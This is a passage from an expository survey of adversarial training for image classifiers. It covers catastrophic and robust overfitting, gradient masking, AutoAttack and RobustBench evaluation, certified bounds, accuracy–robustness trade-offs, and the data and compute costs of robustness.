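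The random start also only postpones the collapse. On CIFAR-10 it raised the largest workable budget from 6/255 to 9/255, and at 10/255 robust accuracy was zero. At a fixed budget, *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) found that it delayed the collapse from about epoch 20 to epoch 70. Free training and two-step PGD also collapse, but at larger budgets. These limits don't carry over to other datasets. On ImageNet, Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw no collapse at 2/255 or 4/255. At 6/255, FGSM with the random start collapsed after three epochs, but plain FGSM did not.

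### Catching and preventing the collapse

Wong and colleagues detect a collapse by running five-step PGD on one training minibatch after each epoch and watching for a sudden drop in robust accuracy. This check can miss a collapse if the attack is too weak. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) reports that after a collapse, robust accuracy was still 86% against three PGD steps of 2/255, although ten steps broke the network. Three steps cover only 6/255, less than the budget of 8/255. Pan also found that the cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200 to 300 batches before the collapse. This earlier sign appears within less than an epoch, so a check once per epoch can miss it.

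Many remedies try to keep the loss nearly linear within the budget. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's GradAlign adds a penalty equal to one minus the gradient alignment. It prevented collapse at budgets up to 32/255 and in runs of up to 200 epochs, but made training about three times slower than FGSM. *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (2022) found that comparing logits instead of gradients took half the time and worked better, and that adding noise to the image was enough to prevent collapse.

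Training with noise seems to give about the same robustness as GradAlign in much less time. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) retrained more than twenty fast adversarial training methods with the same network, schedule and data. N-FGSM, which starts from noise larger than the perturbation budget, reached 47.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. GradAlign reached 48.0% but took almost three times as long to train.

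Researchers still disagree about what causes the collapse. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) argues that successful single-step training depends on recovering from collapses. As evidence, it shows that plain FGSM training stayed robust when a few batches of PGD training followed each collapse. Lin attributes the collapse to perturbed images that fail to fool the network. Training on them distorts the decision boundary, which produces more of them, and suppressing them prevents the collapse. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) explains the collapse as "trigger overfitting", the same process by which a network learns a backdoor. On that account, the network learns to respond to the pattern that FGSM adds instead of becoming less sensitive to perturbations in general.

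Pan saved the weights of an FGSM-trained network every 100 batches, along with a running average of them. Over the 100 batches in which robustness collapsed, PGD accuracy fell from 44% to 11% and clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The averaged weights kept a PGD accuracy of 44% to 46% throughout. Along the straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones, robust accuracy lost 69% to 77% of its value, but the training loss changed by no more than 7.5%. Pan concludes that the training loss barely pushes the weights back.

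The 7.5% figure may understate how much the loss changed. Pan followed the benchmark's protocol, which smooths the labels by 0.4. With ten classes, the loss then cannot fall below about 1.4, and guessing gives 2.3. A 7.5% change could therefore be about a sixth of the range between those two values.

Pan resets the weights to their running average whenever validation accuracy under ten-step PGD drops too far below its best value. Pan's single-step method collapsed in half of its CIFAR-10 runs without the reset and in none with it. With the reset, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.5%, the same as Pan and Yao report for multi-step PGD training with weight averaging. The reset did not work for plain FGSM training, where the running average eventually drifts too. Averaged weights should be evaluated only after recomputing the batch-normalisation statistics, because Pan's showed no advantage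 without this step.

### Robust overfitting

*Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) drew attention to robust overfitting. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) shows the typical pattern on CIFAR-10, in which robust accuracy on training images keeps rising while robust accuracy on test images peaks and then gradually declines. The decline is mild at a budget of 2/255 and more severe at larger ones.

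Multi-step training doesn't prevent robust overfitting. Running PGD on a training minibatch won't reveal it, because the network is robust on the training images. Detecting it requires attacking held-out images throughout the run. GradAlign doesn't prevent it either. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found slightly lower test robustness when they trained with GradAlign for more than 30 epochs, and concluded that robust and catastrophic overfitting are distinct problems.

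Early stopping, which keeps the weights from before the decline, has a smaller downside here than in catastrophic overfitting, because one can finish the run and then return to the best saved version. Pan and Yao choose that version by its accuracy under ten-step PGD on 1,000 held-out CIFAR-10 images. With 1,000 images, a robust accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the best score from 100 epochs will slightly overstate that version's accuracy. The reported accuracy should be measured on images that were not used to choose the version.

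*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) names two likely causes from earlier experiments. One is that the network memorises training examples it cannot classify robustly in a way that generalises. The other is a sharp loss landscape, in which small changes to the weights raise the loss a lot. Weight averaging tends to find flatter regions. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, PGD training scored 50.5% under AutoAttack with averaging and 44.3% without. Both figures are for the best saved version, so averaging probably improves robustness beyond what early stopping achieves.

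Other remedies include data augmentation, sharpness penalties, and the large sets of generated images described earlier. Lin found that networks over-memorise particular training patterns in ordinary, robust and catastrophic overfitting. The three may therefore share a cause, even though they need different checks.

### Gradient masking

Gradient masking was common in early defences. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) recounts how, in 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke seven defences from a single conference. These defences had made gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples, a problem the three researchers called "obfuscated gradients".

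For example, the linear classifier from earlier, with its score of 0.8, could first round every colour value to one of 16 levels, 17/255 apart. A tiny change to a colour value almost never changes the rounded value, so the input gradient is zero and PGD does not move. But if the colour values are spread evenly between thresholds, a change of 8/255 moves 8 out of 17 of them across a threshold, and their rounded values jump by 17/255. The average shift is then 8/255, the same as without rounding, so the earlier perturbation still lowers the score by about 0.96 and flips the prediction.

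To find that perturbation, an attacker runs the rounding step as usual but ignores it when computing the gradient. This is a simple case of backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which replaces the derivative of a step that has no useful gradient with the derivative of a smoother approximation.

Overconfidence can also hide the gradient, as in the earlier example of scaled-up weights. A small gradient can therefore result from successful adversarial training, an overconfident network, or a defence that merely blocks the attack. Adversarial training can itself cause gradient masking. Talluri cites work by Li and colleagues in which TRADES did so for some combinations of batch size, learning rate and β.

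### A sequence of tests

The following tests go roughly from cheap to expensive.

| Test | Result that should raise suspicion |
|---|---|
| FGSM, then PGD with at least ten steps | Accuracy is far lower under PGD, or is higher under PGD than under FGSM |
| More PGD steps and restarts | Accuracy keeps falling instead of levelling off |
| A very large budget | Accuracy does not fall to zero |
| An attack without gradients | It fools the model on many images where PGD failed |
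| AutoAttack | Accuracy is far below the PGD result |
| An attack adapted to the defence | Accuracy is clearly below the AutoAttack result |

PGD should be at least as strong as FGSM. If accuracy is much lower under PGD than under FGSM, that suggests catastrophic overfitting. If FGSM is stronger, either PGD's longer search is following misleading gradients or its step size is wrong.

In Pan and Yao's CIFAR-10 results, going from 20 to 50 PGD steps lowered accuracy by less than half a point for almost every method. The exception was ELLE, which encourages the loss to be locally linear. Its accuracy dropped by 1.7 points, from 48.9% to 47.2%. Under AutoAttack, ELLE averaged only 32.5% across three runs, with a standard deviation of 25.3 points.

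A spread that large means one of the runs had almost no robustness. If the other two runs had similar scores, that run scored about 47% against PGD with ten steps, 42% with 20, 37% with 50, and 3% against AutoAttack. The ten-step score would have looked acceptable, and the benchmark uses ten-step PGD to choose which version of each network to keep.

The large-budget test works because we know in advance how far a successful attack should lower accuracy. At a budget of 0.5, an attacker can make every image the same grey, so a ten-class model cannot get more than about 10% right on a balanced test set. At a budget of 1, the attacker can replace the image with any other, so accuracy should be zero. If accuracy stays above these levels, the attack has failed. Accuracy should also never rise as the budget grows.

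An attack without gradients uses only the model's outputs, so it has less information than PGD and should normally do worse. If it does better, the model's gradients are probably misleading. Perturbations made on a different model provide a similar check, because they don't use the defended model's gradients either.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

AutoAttack, introduced by Croce and Hein in 2020, runs four attacks that the user doesn't need to tune. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One maximises cross-entropy and the other maximises the difference-of-logits ratio loss. The third, FAB, is a minimum-norm attack. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It changes square patches of the input at random and keeps the changes that help the attack.

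The difference-of-logits ratio deals with overconfidence. If z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits, it is

$$-\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}} .$$

Multiplying every logit by ten changes the numerator and denominator equally, so the ratio and its gradient stay the same.

The attacks run in sequence, and an image counts as robust only if the model still classifies it correctly under every attack. Suppose a model classifies 80 of 100 clean images correctly. One attack fools it on 30 of these, and another on 25, including 10 that the first missed. Robust accuracy is then 40%, whereas the first attack alone would give 50% and the second alone 55%. Adding another attack could lower this figure but not raise it, so it is an upper bound on true robust accuracy.

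Croce and Hein re-evaluated more than 50 published models. According to Talluri, in all but one case they found lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, often by more than 10 points. Some gap between AutoAttack and PGD accuracy is normal, however. In Pan and Yao's CIFAR-10 table, AutoAttack accuracy was typically 2 to 6 points below 50-step PGD accuracy.

RobustBench applies AutoAttack to submitted models at a fixed norm and budget. Each entry lists clean accuracy, AutoAttack accuracy, and the lowest accuracy under any known attack. RobustBench ranks models by the lowest known accuracy, which matters because researchers sometimes find more adversarial examples after a model is published. The site also marks evaluations that may be unreliable and models that used extra data.

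### Attacks adapted to the defence

A fixed suite of attacks can overestimate robustness because it isn't adapted to the defence being tested. MeanSparse adds an extra operation to an adversarially trained network, which raised the network's AutoAttack accuracy on RobustBench's CIFAR-100 list from 42.67% to 44.78%. An attack using BPDA then reduced accuracy to 42.25%, slightly below the best known result for the original network, so the whole apparent improvement came from AutoAttack's failure to handle the added operation.

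Adapting an attack means finding what in the defence blocks it and working around that. For a non-differentiable step, the attacker can use BPDA. For a random step, the attacker should average gradients over many random draws and score the perturbation over many draws too. Diffusion purification, for example, uses an image generator to clean each input before classification. Talluri cites work by Kassis and colleagues in which this defence's robustness collapsed once they computed the gradients correctly and sampled enough of the randomness, even with a majority vote over several purified copies.

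The loss function may need to change as well. Guo and colleagues found that one term of the loss can dominate the gradient and steer an attack in a poor direction. According to Talluri, their attack, which separates the terms, was stronger than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. A new defence should therefore at least score well against AutoAttack, and its designers should also show that they tried seriously to break it.

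### Curves and certified bounds

Robust accuracy measured at one perturbation budget also gives little information about robust accuracy at other budgets. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) combine several minimum-norm attacks and keep the smallest successful perturbation for each image. The share of images whose smallest perturbation exceeds ε estimates robust accuracy at that ε, so a single evaluation covers every budget. They chose the combination using 17 models, adding whichever attack improved the estimate most per pass through the network, and tested it on 13 others.

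With 12,000 passes per image, the combination was at least as strong as AutoAttack on all 13 test models at the standard ℓ2 budgets, lowering robust accuracy by an average of 1.5 points. For one ImageNet network by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, it lowered ℓ2 robust accuracy from 20.3% to 15.5%. At the standard ℓ∞ budgets, AutoAttack was still stronger by an average of 0.2 points.

The curves also show that rankings depend on the budget. Under ℓ2 attacks, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places as the budget changed. Under ℓ∞ attacks, all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two. Extra passes can only lower a curve, so evaluators can stop testing early if, for example, a new model's curve after 4,000 passes already lies below an established model's curve after 12,000. Every attack in the combination uses gradients, and Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the combination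 does not faithfully test defences that mask them. Testing those defences still requires AutoAttack's gradient-free attack.

A certified bound is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, because it counts only the images for which a proof rules out every successful perturbation within the budget. Wong and colleagues computed the exact robust accuracy of a small PGD-trained MNIST network at a budget of 0.1. It was 96.7%, compared with 97.66% under PGD, so the attack had overestimated robustness by about one point. The same calculation was too slow at a budget of 0.3 or for larger datasets. Other methods scale better, but the accuracy they certify is usually much lower than the accuracy under attack, and the true value could lie anywhere between the two. One of them, randomised smoothing, classifies many noisy copies of an input and derives an ℓ2 guarantee from the votes. Certificates can also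 be wrong if the software that produces them has bugs, and Talluri notes that He and colleagues found bugs in three established verifiers.

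## What robustness costs in accuracy, data and compute

Robust image classifiers are still less accurate on clean images than the best ordinary ones, and they take more data and computation to train. The table gives some of the best published results for adversarially trained networks on the two CIFAR datasets. Robust accuracy is measured under AutoAttack, and every network's training data included generated images.

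| Dataset | Budget | Source | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | Wu and colleagues, 2025 | 95.76% | 74.97% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | Wu and colleagues, 2025 | 97.00% | 86.06% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | Wu and colleagues, 2025 | 82.45% | 44.07% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | RobustBench leader, 2023 | 75.22% | 42.67% |

RobustBench's CIFAR-100 list has no entries later than 2024, so the figures from Wu and colleagues are their own measurements.

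For ImageNet, *VanillaBench* lists robust models with up to 64% robust accuracy at 4/255 and up to 84% clean accuracy, though not necessarily in the same model. These ranges need some caution, because its CIFAR-100 range reaches 54%, about ten points above both CIFAR-100 results in the table. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) reported about 71% robust accuracy at 4/255 for a very large vision transformer trained on a web-scale image collection.

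*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports higher robust accuracies than any in the table, with 76.63% on CIFAR-10 and 50.44% on CIFAR-100, for a randomised defence that never trains on adversarial examples. The evaluation used a version of AutoAttack that averages gradients over 20 random draws. Randomised defences have often lost much of their robustness once someone adapted an attack to them, so this result needs an independent test.

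The ordinary reference networks in *VanillaBench* score 99.44% on CIFAR-10 and 92.12% on CIFAR-100. The clean accuracy of Wu and colleagues' ℓ∞ models is about 4 and 10 points lower. Part of that gap comes from differences between the networks themselves, so *VanillaBench* also compares each robust model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar architecture. This comparison better measures how much adversarial training reduces accuracy.

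Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy more when no extra training images are used. *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) collects published results for small residual networks trained only on CIFAR-10. The most robust network had 83.4% clean accuracy and 53.7% robust accuracy, while one of the most accurate had 88.3% clean and 46.6% robust. An ordinarily trained ResNet-18 has a clean accuracy of about 94%.

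### An example where the cost is unavoidable

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) presents a problem in which no classifier can have both high clean accuracy and high robust accuracy, however much training data it has. The label y is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. Many weak features, say 10,000, each have a mean of 0.02y and a variance of 1.

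The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 50.8% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.02y and a standard deviation of 1/√10,000, or 0.01. The mean is two standard deviations from zero, so the sign of the average matches the label 97.7% of the time.

Suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to ε = 0.04. Moving each weak feature by 0.04 against the label changes the mean of their average from 0.02y to −0.02y, and the classifier is right only 2.3% of the time. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.04 cannot flip its sign. A classifier that uses only the strong feature therefore has 95% accuracy with or without the attack.

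Combining the two kinds of feature in the best way for clean inputs gives 99.2% clean accuracy but only 9.8% robust accuracy. To get above 95% on clean inputs, a classifier must sometimes overrule the strong feature when the weak ones disagree with it. Consider inputs whose strong feature is −1 and whose weak features point to +1. Only 5% of clean inputs with label +1 look like this, but an attacker can make 95% of the inputs with label −1 look the same. Answering +1 therefore gains 5% of one class and loses 95% of the other. The general bound has the same ratio:

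$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{0.95}{0.05} \times \text{clean error} = 19 \times \text{clean error}.$$

A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can thus have at most 19% robust accuracy.

The example shows a trade-off only if the budget is large enough. With ε = 0.003, the weak average is still right 95.5% of the time under attack, so it beats the strong feature both with and without an attack. The example also assumes that no feature the attacker is unable to change predicts the label correctly more than 95% of the time. Photographs probably break this assumption, because people can usually still recognise the object after a change of 8/255.

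### Are real images like this?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy Versus Robustness*, measured how far apart images of different classes are. In the CIFAR-10 training set, the closest two images from different classes had an ℓ∞ distance of about 0.21, or 54/255. Perturbing each by up to 8/255 therefore can't make them identical, and a classifier that gives every point the class of its nearest training image would be perfectly accurate and robust to such perturbations on the training set. Yang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is not inherent. They attributed it to training methods that either let the network's output change too sharply with its input or generalise poorly. Adding dropout, which switches off random units during training, improved generalisation.

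However, distances between sampled images are weak evidence that the classes are separated. Inputs drawn from the Tsipras example would pass the same test, even though no classifier for that problem is both accurate and robust. Among its 10,000 noisy features, at least one nearly always differs by several units between two inputs, far more than twice the budget of 0.04. Yang and colleagues have shown that a robust classifier exists for the images in the dataset, but extending this to new images requires assuming that the classes themselves are separated.

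*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) offers a different explanation. Because the training set is finite, training on perturbed inputs can raise the error on clean inputs even if every label is correct and the model can represent the true answer.

A small regression problem shows how. A linear model predicts a number from two independent inputs, a and b, which have mean zero and variances of 1 and 0.01. The correct answer is always 10b. With both weights at zero, the model's mean squared error is 100 × 0.01 = 1. The model is then trained on one correctly labelled example, with a = 1, b = 1 and the answer 10. Many pairs of weights fit this example, and a training method that favours small weights gives 5 and 5. The mean squared error is now 25 × 1 + 25 × 0.01 = 25.25. The correct example has made the error about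 25 times larger because the model now puts a weight of 5 on a, which varies widely but has no effect on the answer.

Unlabelled data can repair this by showing that a varies far more than b. The learner can then choose weights that fit the new example while changing its predictions on typical inputs as little as possible. The weights become about 0.1 and 9.9, and the error drops to about 0.01. Raghunathan and colleagues prove for linear regression that this procedure never does worse on clean inputs than the original model. On CIFAR-10, they found that the gap in clean error between adversarial and ordinary training narrowed as the training set grew.

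Results on larger datasets suggest that their explanation accounts for much of the loss in accuracy. The table compares four CIFAR-100 entries on RobustBench, all of which use the WideResNet-70-16 architecture.

| Year | Additional images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | None | 60.86% | 30.03% |
| 2020 | Real images | 69.15% | 36.88% |
| 2021 | 1 million generated | 63.56% | 34.64% |
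| 2023 | 50 million generated | 75.22% | 42.67% |

The first two rows are the cleanest comparison because they come from the same paper. Adding real images improved clean accuracy by 8.3 points and robust accuracy by 6.9. The networks were therefore not yet at a limit like the one in the Tsipras example, where extra data could not improve both. Even with enough data, robustness might still require a smaller loss of clean accuracy.

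### Why robust training needs more data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that robust learning can need many more examples than ordinary learning. In their main model, inputs have d entries and come from two classes with opposite means and the same Gaussian noise. For a suitable noise level, one labelled example is enough to learn an accurate classifier, but learning one that is robust to perturbations up to a fixed size takes a number of examples that grows at least in proportion to √d / log d.

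Suppose inputs have 10,000 entries. Each entry has a mean of +1 or −1, depending on the class, plus noise with a standard deviation of 6. The best linear classifier has weights of +1 and −1 that match the signs of the class mean. A learner with one labelled example can only use that example as its weights, so each weight is the correct value plus noise. On clean inputs, the errors in the weights mostly cancel, and the classifier is right about 99.7% of the time.

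Under an ℓ∞ attack, the errors in the learned weights add up, as in the earlier linear example. The attack lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which is about 48,500 for the learned weights but only 10,000 for the ideal ones. At ε = 0.25, the learned classifier's robust accuracy is about 28%, while the ideal classifier's is almost 100%. Averaging ten labelled examples instead of one shrinks the errors and raises the learned classifier's robust accuracy to almost 100%, but improves its clean accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points.

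The extra examples do not need labels. The classifier learned from one example is right 99.7% of the time, so it can label ten new inputs itself, and averaging those works almost as well as using true labels. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) prove that a number of unlabelled examples proportional to √d closes the gap in Schmidt and colleagues' model. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) had already used the idea in practice in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*. They added 500,000 unlabelled web images to CIFAR-10, labelled them with an ordinary classifier, and improved on the best robust accuracy at the time by over 5 points.

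The lower bound doesn't apply to every kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues also studied inputs whose entries are all +1 or −1, a rough model of the nearly black-and-white MNIST digits. On this data, linear classifiers still need many more examples to become robust, but a classifier that first applies a threshold to each entry does not.

Generated images have largely replaced unlabelled ones. In Wu and colleagues' comparison of data mixes, a network trained only on generated images reached 94.4% clean accuracy and 73.6% robust accuracy against 40-step PGD. It performed almost identically to the network trained on the best mix of real and generated images, and far better than the one trained only on real images.

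This result is surprising because the image generator was itself trained on the CIFAR-10 training set, so its images can't contain much information about the classes that wasn't already in those 50,000 photographs. Adversarial training on the photographs alone must therefore leave a lot of that information unused, probably because the network memorises the photographs. Networks trained this way were evidently well short of Schmidt and colleagues' bound on what any method can learn from a given number of examples.

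### Compute and the predicted ceiling

Wang notes that adversarial training is hard to scale up because it runs an attack at every training step. Wu and colleagues trained two transformers on a TPU v4-256, a large group of Google's specialised chips, in batches of 1,024 images. If an epoch is 50,000 images, the smaller model needed about 2.6 hours for 2,000 epochs, and the larger one needed about 43 hours for 10,000 epochs, roughly 16 times as long.

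This 16-fold increase in computation reduced the robust error from 28.7% to 25.0%, about an eighth. If each further 16-fold increase had the same effect, reaching 90% robust accuracy would take nearly seven more such increases, or more than 100 million times the computation. Two data points are a poor basis for extrapolation, but more careful work reaches a similar conclusion.

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer et al., 2024) fitted curves that predict robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from network size, the amount of training data and the quality of the generated images. The curves showed that earlier record-holders had used computation inefficiently. By balancing these three factors better, the researchers beat the previous record with 20% less computation for training and 70% less per prediction. Their best network reached about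 74% robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

The same curves predict that robust accuracy will grow slowly and then level off at about 90%. To find out why, the researchers showed people the attacked images that had fooled their best network. They estimate that people would also reach about 90%, because some of the attacked images no longer look like their original class. The network misclassifies 26 of every 100 attacked images. If people recognise every image the network does, they also recognise about 16 of those 26.

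The estimate comes from a small study and a long extrapolation on one dataset of tiny images, some of which are hard to recognise even without an attack. An attack designed to fool people might lower the human score further. The newer results fit the prediction so far. Wu and colleagues changed the architecture and gained only about one percentage point over Bartoldson and colleagues' best network. Even the untested claim of 76.63% is far below 90%.

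The human comparison also bears on the dispute over whether the trade-off is inherent. For roughly one image in ten, the budget of 8/255 may be large enough to change what the picture shows, so it is unreasonable to demand the original label. Yang and colleagues' distances would not reveal this, because an image can become unrecognisable without coming close to any other image in the dataset. But people still do about 15 points better than the best adversarially trained networks, and ambiguous images cannot explain this part of the gap.

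### Some classes lose more than others

Average accuracy hides large differences between classes. In *To Be Robust or to Be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with PGD. The model had 93% clean accuracy and 67% robust accuracy at 8/255 on cars, but only 65% and 17% on cats.

Some classes are harder than others even for ordinary networks, but adversarial training can widen the difference. Suppose a classifier separates two classes using a single feature, which has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 in class A, and a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 in class B. A threshold of −0.17 gives the fewest mistakes on clean inputs, misclassifying 4.8% of A and 12.1% of B.

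Against an attacker who can move the feature by 0.5 in either direction, the best threshold is 0.12. This threshold raises the average error on clean inputs by only 1.6 points, but the error on B rises to 18.9% while the error on A falls to 1.3%. The attack brings the two classes closer together, and the best threshold then misclassifies more of the widely spread class, B, and less of the compact class, A.

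Anyone who plans to deploy a robust model should therefore check clean and robust accuracy for each class, especially if mistakes on some classes are more harmful than mistakes on others.

### Recent attempts to reduce the cost

Researchers claim that several methods from the past two years improve clean and robust accuracy together. Wang, Liu and colleagues reported the most striking gain, with their dummy-class method, DUCAT. They had noticed that, for more than 80% of CIFAR-10 test images, four different adversarially trained networks either all withstood a PGD attack or all failed. They concluded that requiring a network to assign the same class to a clean image and its perturbed version is too strict.

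DUCAT therefore doubles the number of outputs, giving CIFAR-10 ten real classes and ten dummy classes. In the last part of training, the target for a clean cat image is 75% "cat" and 25% "dummy cat", while the target for an adversarial cat image is entirely "dummy cat". When the network predicts a dummy class, a separate step converts it to the corresponding real class. For a PGD-trained ResNet-18, the method raised clean accuracy from 82.9% to 88.8% and robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.7% to 58.6%.

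However, the evaluation had a serious gap because it assumed that the attacker knows everything about the network except how it converts dummy classes to real ones. Suppose an image of a cat scores 4 for "cat", 3 for "dummy cat" and 2 for "dog". AutoAttack tries to make any other class outscore "cat", and the easiest way is to raise "dummy cat". It then counts this as a success and stops without having searched for a way to produce "dog", but the network converts "dummy cat" back to "cat".

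Keeping the conversion secret is unlikely to help much. The training targets give a quarter of the probability on a clean image to the dummy partner of its class, so an attacker who sees the outputs could find the pairs from a few clean images.

Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, built an attack that lowers the scores of the true class and its dummy class at the same time. It reduced DUCAT's robust accuracy from 58.61% to 29.52%, or to 26.42% in a stronger version with 1,000 steps. That is at least 17 points below the PGD-trained network that DUCAT was meant to improve. Other methods in the researchers' own comparison had similar clean accuracy and a reported robust accuracy of 44% to 47%, so DUCAT made the trade-off worse.

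DUCAT's results already showed one of the warning signs described earlier, accuracy that does not fall close to zero at a very large perturbation budget. At 32/255, AutoAttack left the PGD-trained network with 0.4% accuracy but the DUCAT network with 6.7%.

Two later methods by the same lead author keep the original classes and so avoid this flaw. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (Wang and Liu, 2025) introduces the first, RPAT. Wang and Liu found that the network's internal response to an image changes less under perturbations that still fool it than under those it withstands. They argue that adversarial training makes this response too consistent, and that it should change smoothly as an image approaches the decision boundary. They report a better trade-off between accuracy and robustness than four standard methods and 12 newer ones.

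The second method, RAAT, starts from an experiment in *Robust Alignment*. Wang, Ye and colleagues picked out training images that the network classified correctly but that an attack could get misclassified with a tenth of the usual perturbation budget. Weakening the perturbations on these images barely affected robust accuracy and could improve clean accuracy, but weakening them on the other images greatly reduced robustness. This fits Ding and colleagues' earlier argument that a perturbation much larger than an image's distance from the decision boundary may not push the boundary away from the image.

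RAAT therefore uses smaller perturbations for images near the boundary. It also makes two randomly altered copies of each image, attacks both, and blends the attacked copies. It trains the network so that its prediction on the blend matches the same blend of its predictions on the two clean copies. In the reported experiments, RAAT improved on four standard methods and 14 newer ones.

Both methods encourage the network's output to change gradually along a perturbation, which resembles the local linearity that ELLE encouraged. Models trained with ELLE could appear robust under PGD even when they had almost no robustness under AutoAttack, so RPAT and RAAT should also be tested with attacks designed for them. RPAT's code is public, which makes it easier to test.

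Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, change the goal to a network that withstands most random perturbations, even if a rare one still fools it. Their method starts from random noise and takes 100 steps. Each step adds a little noise and moves the image towards a higher loss while pulling it back towards the original. Images with a very high loss then count for less in training.

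The table compares it with ordinary PGD training for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The last two columns give the share of random perturbations the network withstood at two noise scales.

| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD, 20 steps, 8/255 | Noise, scale 0.1 | Noise, scale 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 82.0% | 45.8% | 95.3% | 77.0% |
| Probabilistic | 82.4% | 32.5% | 95.5% | 80.6% |

The method loses 13.3 points of worst-case robustness, which is too much to call nominal, as the researchers do. It gains 3.6 points at the larger noise scale and almost nothing at the smaller one. The researchers used only 20-step attacks to test worst-case robustness, so it is probably lower than they measured. The method could suit a system that faces random noise and no attacker, but it doesn't reduce the trade-offs that worst-case robustness requires.

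The image weighting also seems too weak to explain the gains attributed to it. Each image's weight is e^(−0.001 × loss), so even an image with a loss of 5 counts for only 0.5% less than one with a loss of zero. In one comparison, adding the weighting to FGSM training raised accuracy under PGD from 0.00% to 42.63%. If the weighting was equally slight there, a likelier explanation is that catastrophic overfitting happened to occur only in the unweighted run.

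MixedNUTS, an older approach with stronger evidence behind it, combines the outputs of an accurate ordinary network and a robust one without retraining either. On CIFAR-100, its 2024 RobustBench entry has 83.08% clean accuracy, almost 8 points above the leading single network on the list. Its robust accuracy, measured with an attack that adapts to the model, is 41.80%, less than a point below that network's. It must run two large networks for every prediction.

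## Inputs outside the trained perturbation set, including text

Robustness to one perturbation set carries over only partly to others. It usually decreases gradually as the attacker makes larger ℓ∞ changes, but it can almost disappear when the attacker switches to another norm or rotates the image. Transfer is harder for language models because attackers change words, while adversarial training often perturbs the vectors that represent them.

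### Larger budgets

Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained a separate ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for each of several ℓ∞ budgets and attacked every network at every budget with 20-step PGD. The last row of the table gives the results for a single network that receives the budget as an extra input.

| Training budget | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
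|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.09% | 8.94% | 0.14% | 0.00% |
| 2/255 | 91.11% | 79.28% | 61.39% | 28.68% |
| 4/255 | 88.51% | 78.61% | 65.51% | 36.57% |
| 8/255 | 84.07% | 75.82% | 65.71% | 43.10% |
| Budget as input | 93.85% | 80.49% | 66.36% | 45.16% |

The network trained at 4/255 still has 36.57% robust accuracy against attacks at 8/255, only 6.5 points below the network trained at 8/255. The two networks do equally well against attacks at 4/255. The main drawback of training at 8/255 is that clean accuracy is 4.4 points lower.

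On MNIST, robustness ends much more abruptly. A network trained at 0.3 has very little robustness at 0.4, as Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) note in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. This is probably because of the thresholds that Mądry and colleagues' network learned. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) found in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* that the network's dominant filters output zero until a pixel exceeds either 0.3 or 0.7. An attacker with a budget of 0.3 cannot raise a black pixel above the lower threshold, but one with a budget of 0.4 can do so everywhere in the image.

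Hou and Liu's single network uses the attack budget to rescale and shift its internal features. It adds only 4.6% more parameters and beats the specialised network at each of the three attack budgets in the table, though its clean accuracy is 1.2 points below that of the ordinarily trained network. Its 93.85% clean accuracy and 45.16% robust accuracy come from different settings of the budget input, but the attack is unknown in deployment. Hou and Liu report that the network also works when the setting does not match the attack. The method is less reliable on other data. On Tiny-ImageNet, a larger version scored 21.82% at 8/255, compared with 39.61% for ordinary adversarial training at that budget.

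### Why two norms can conflict

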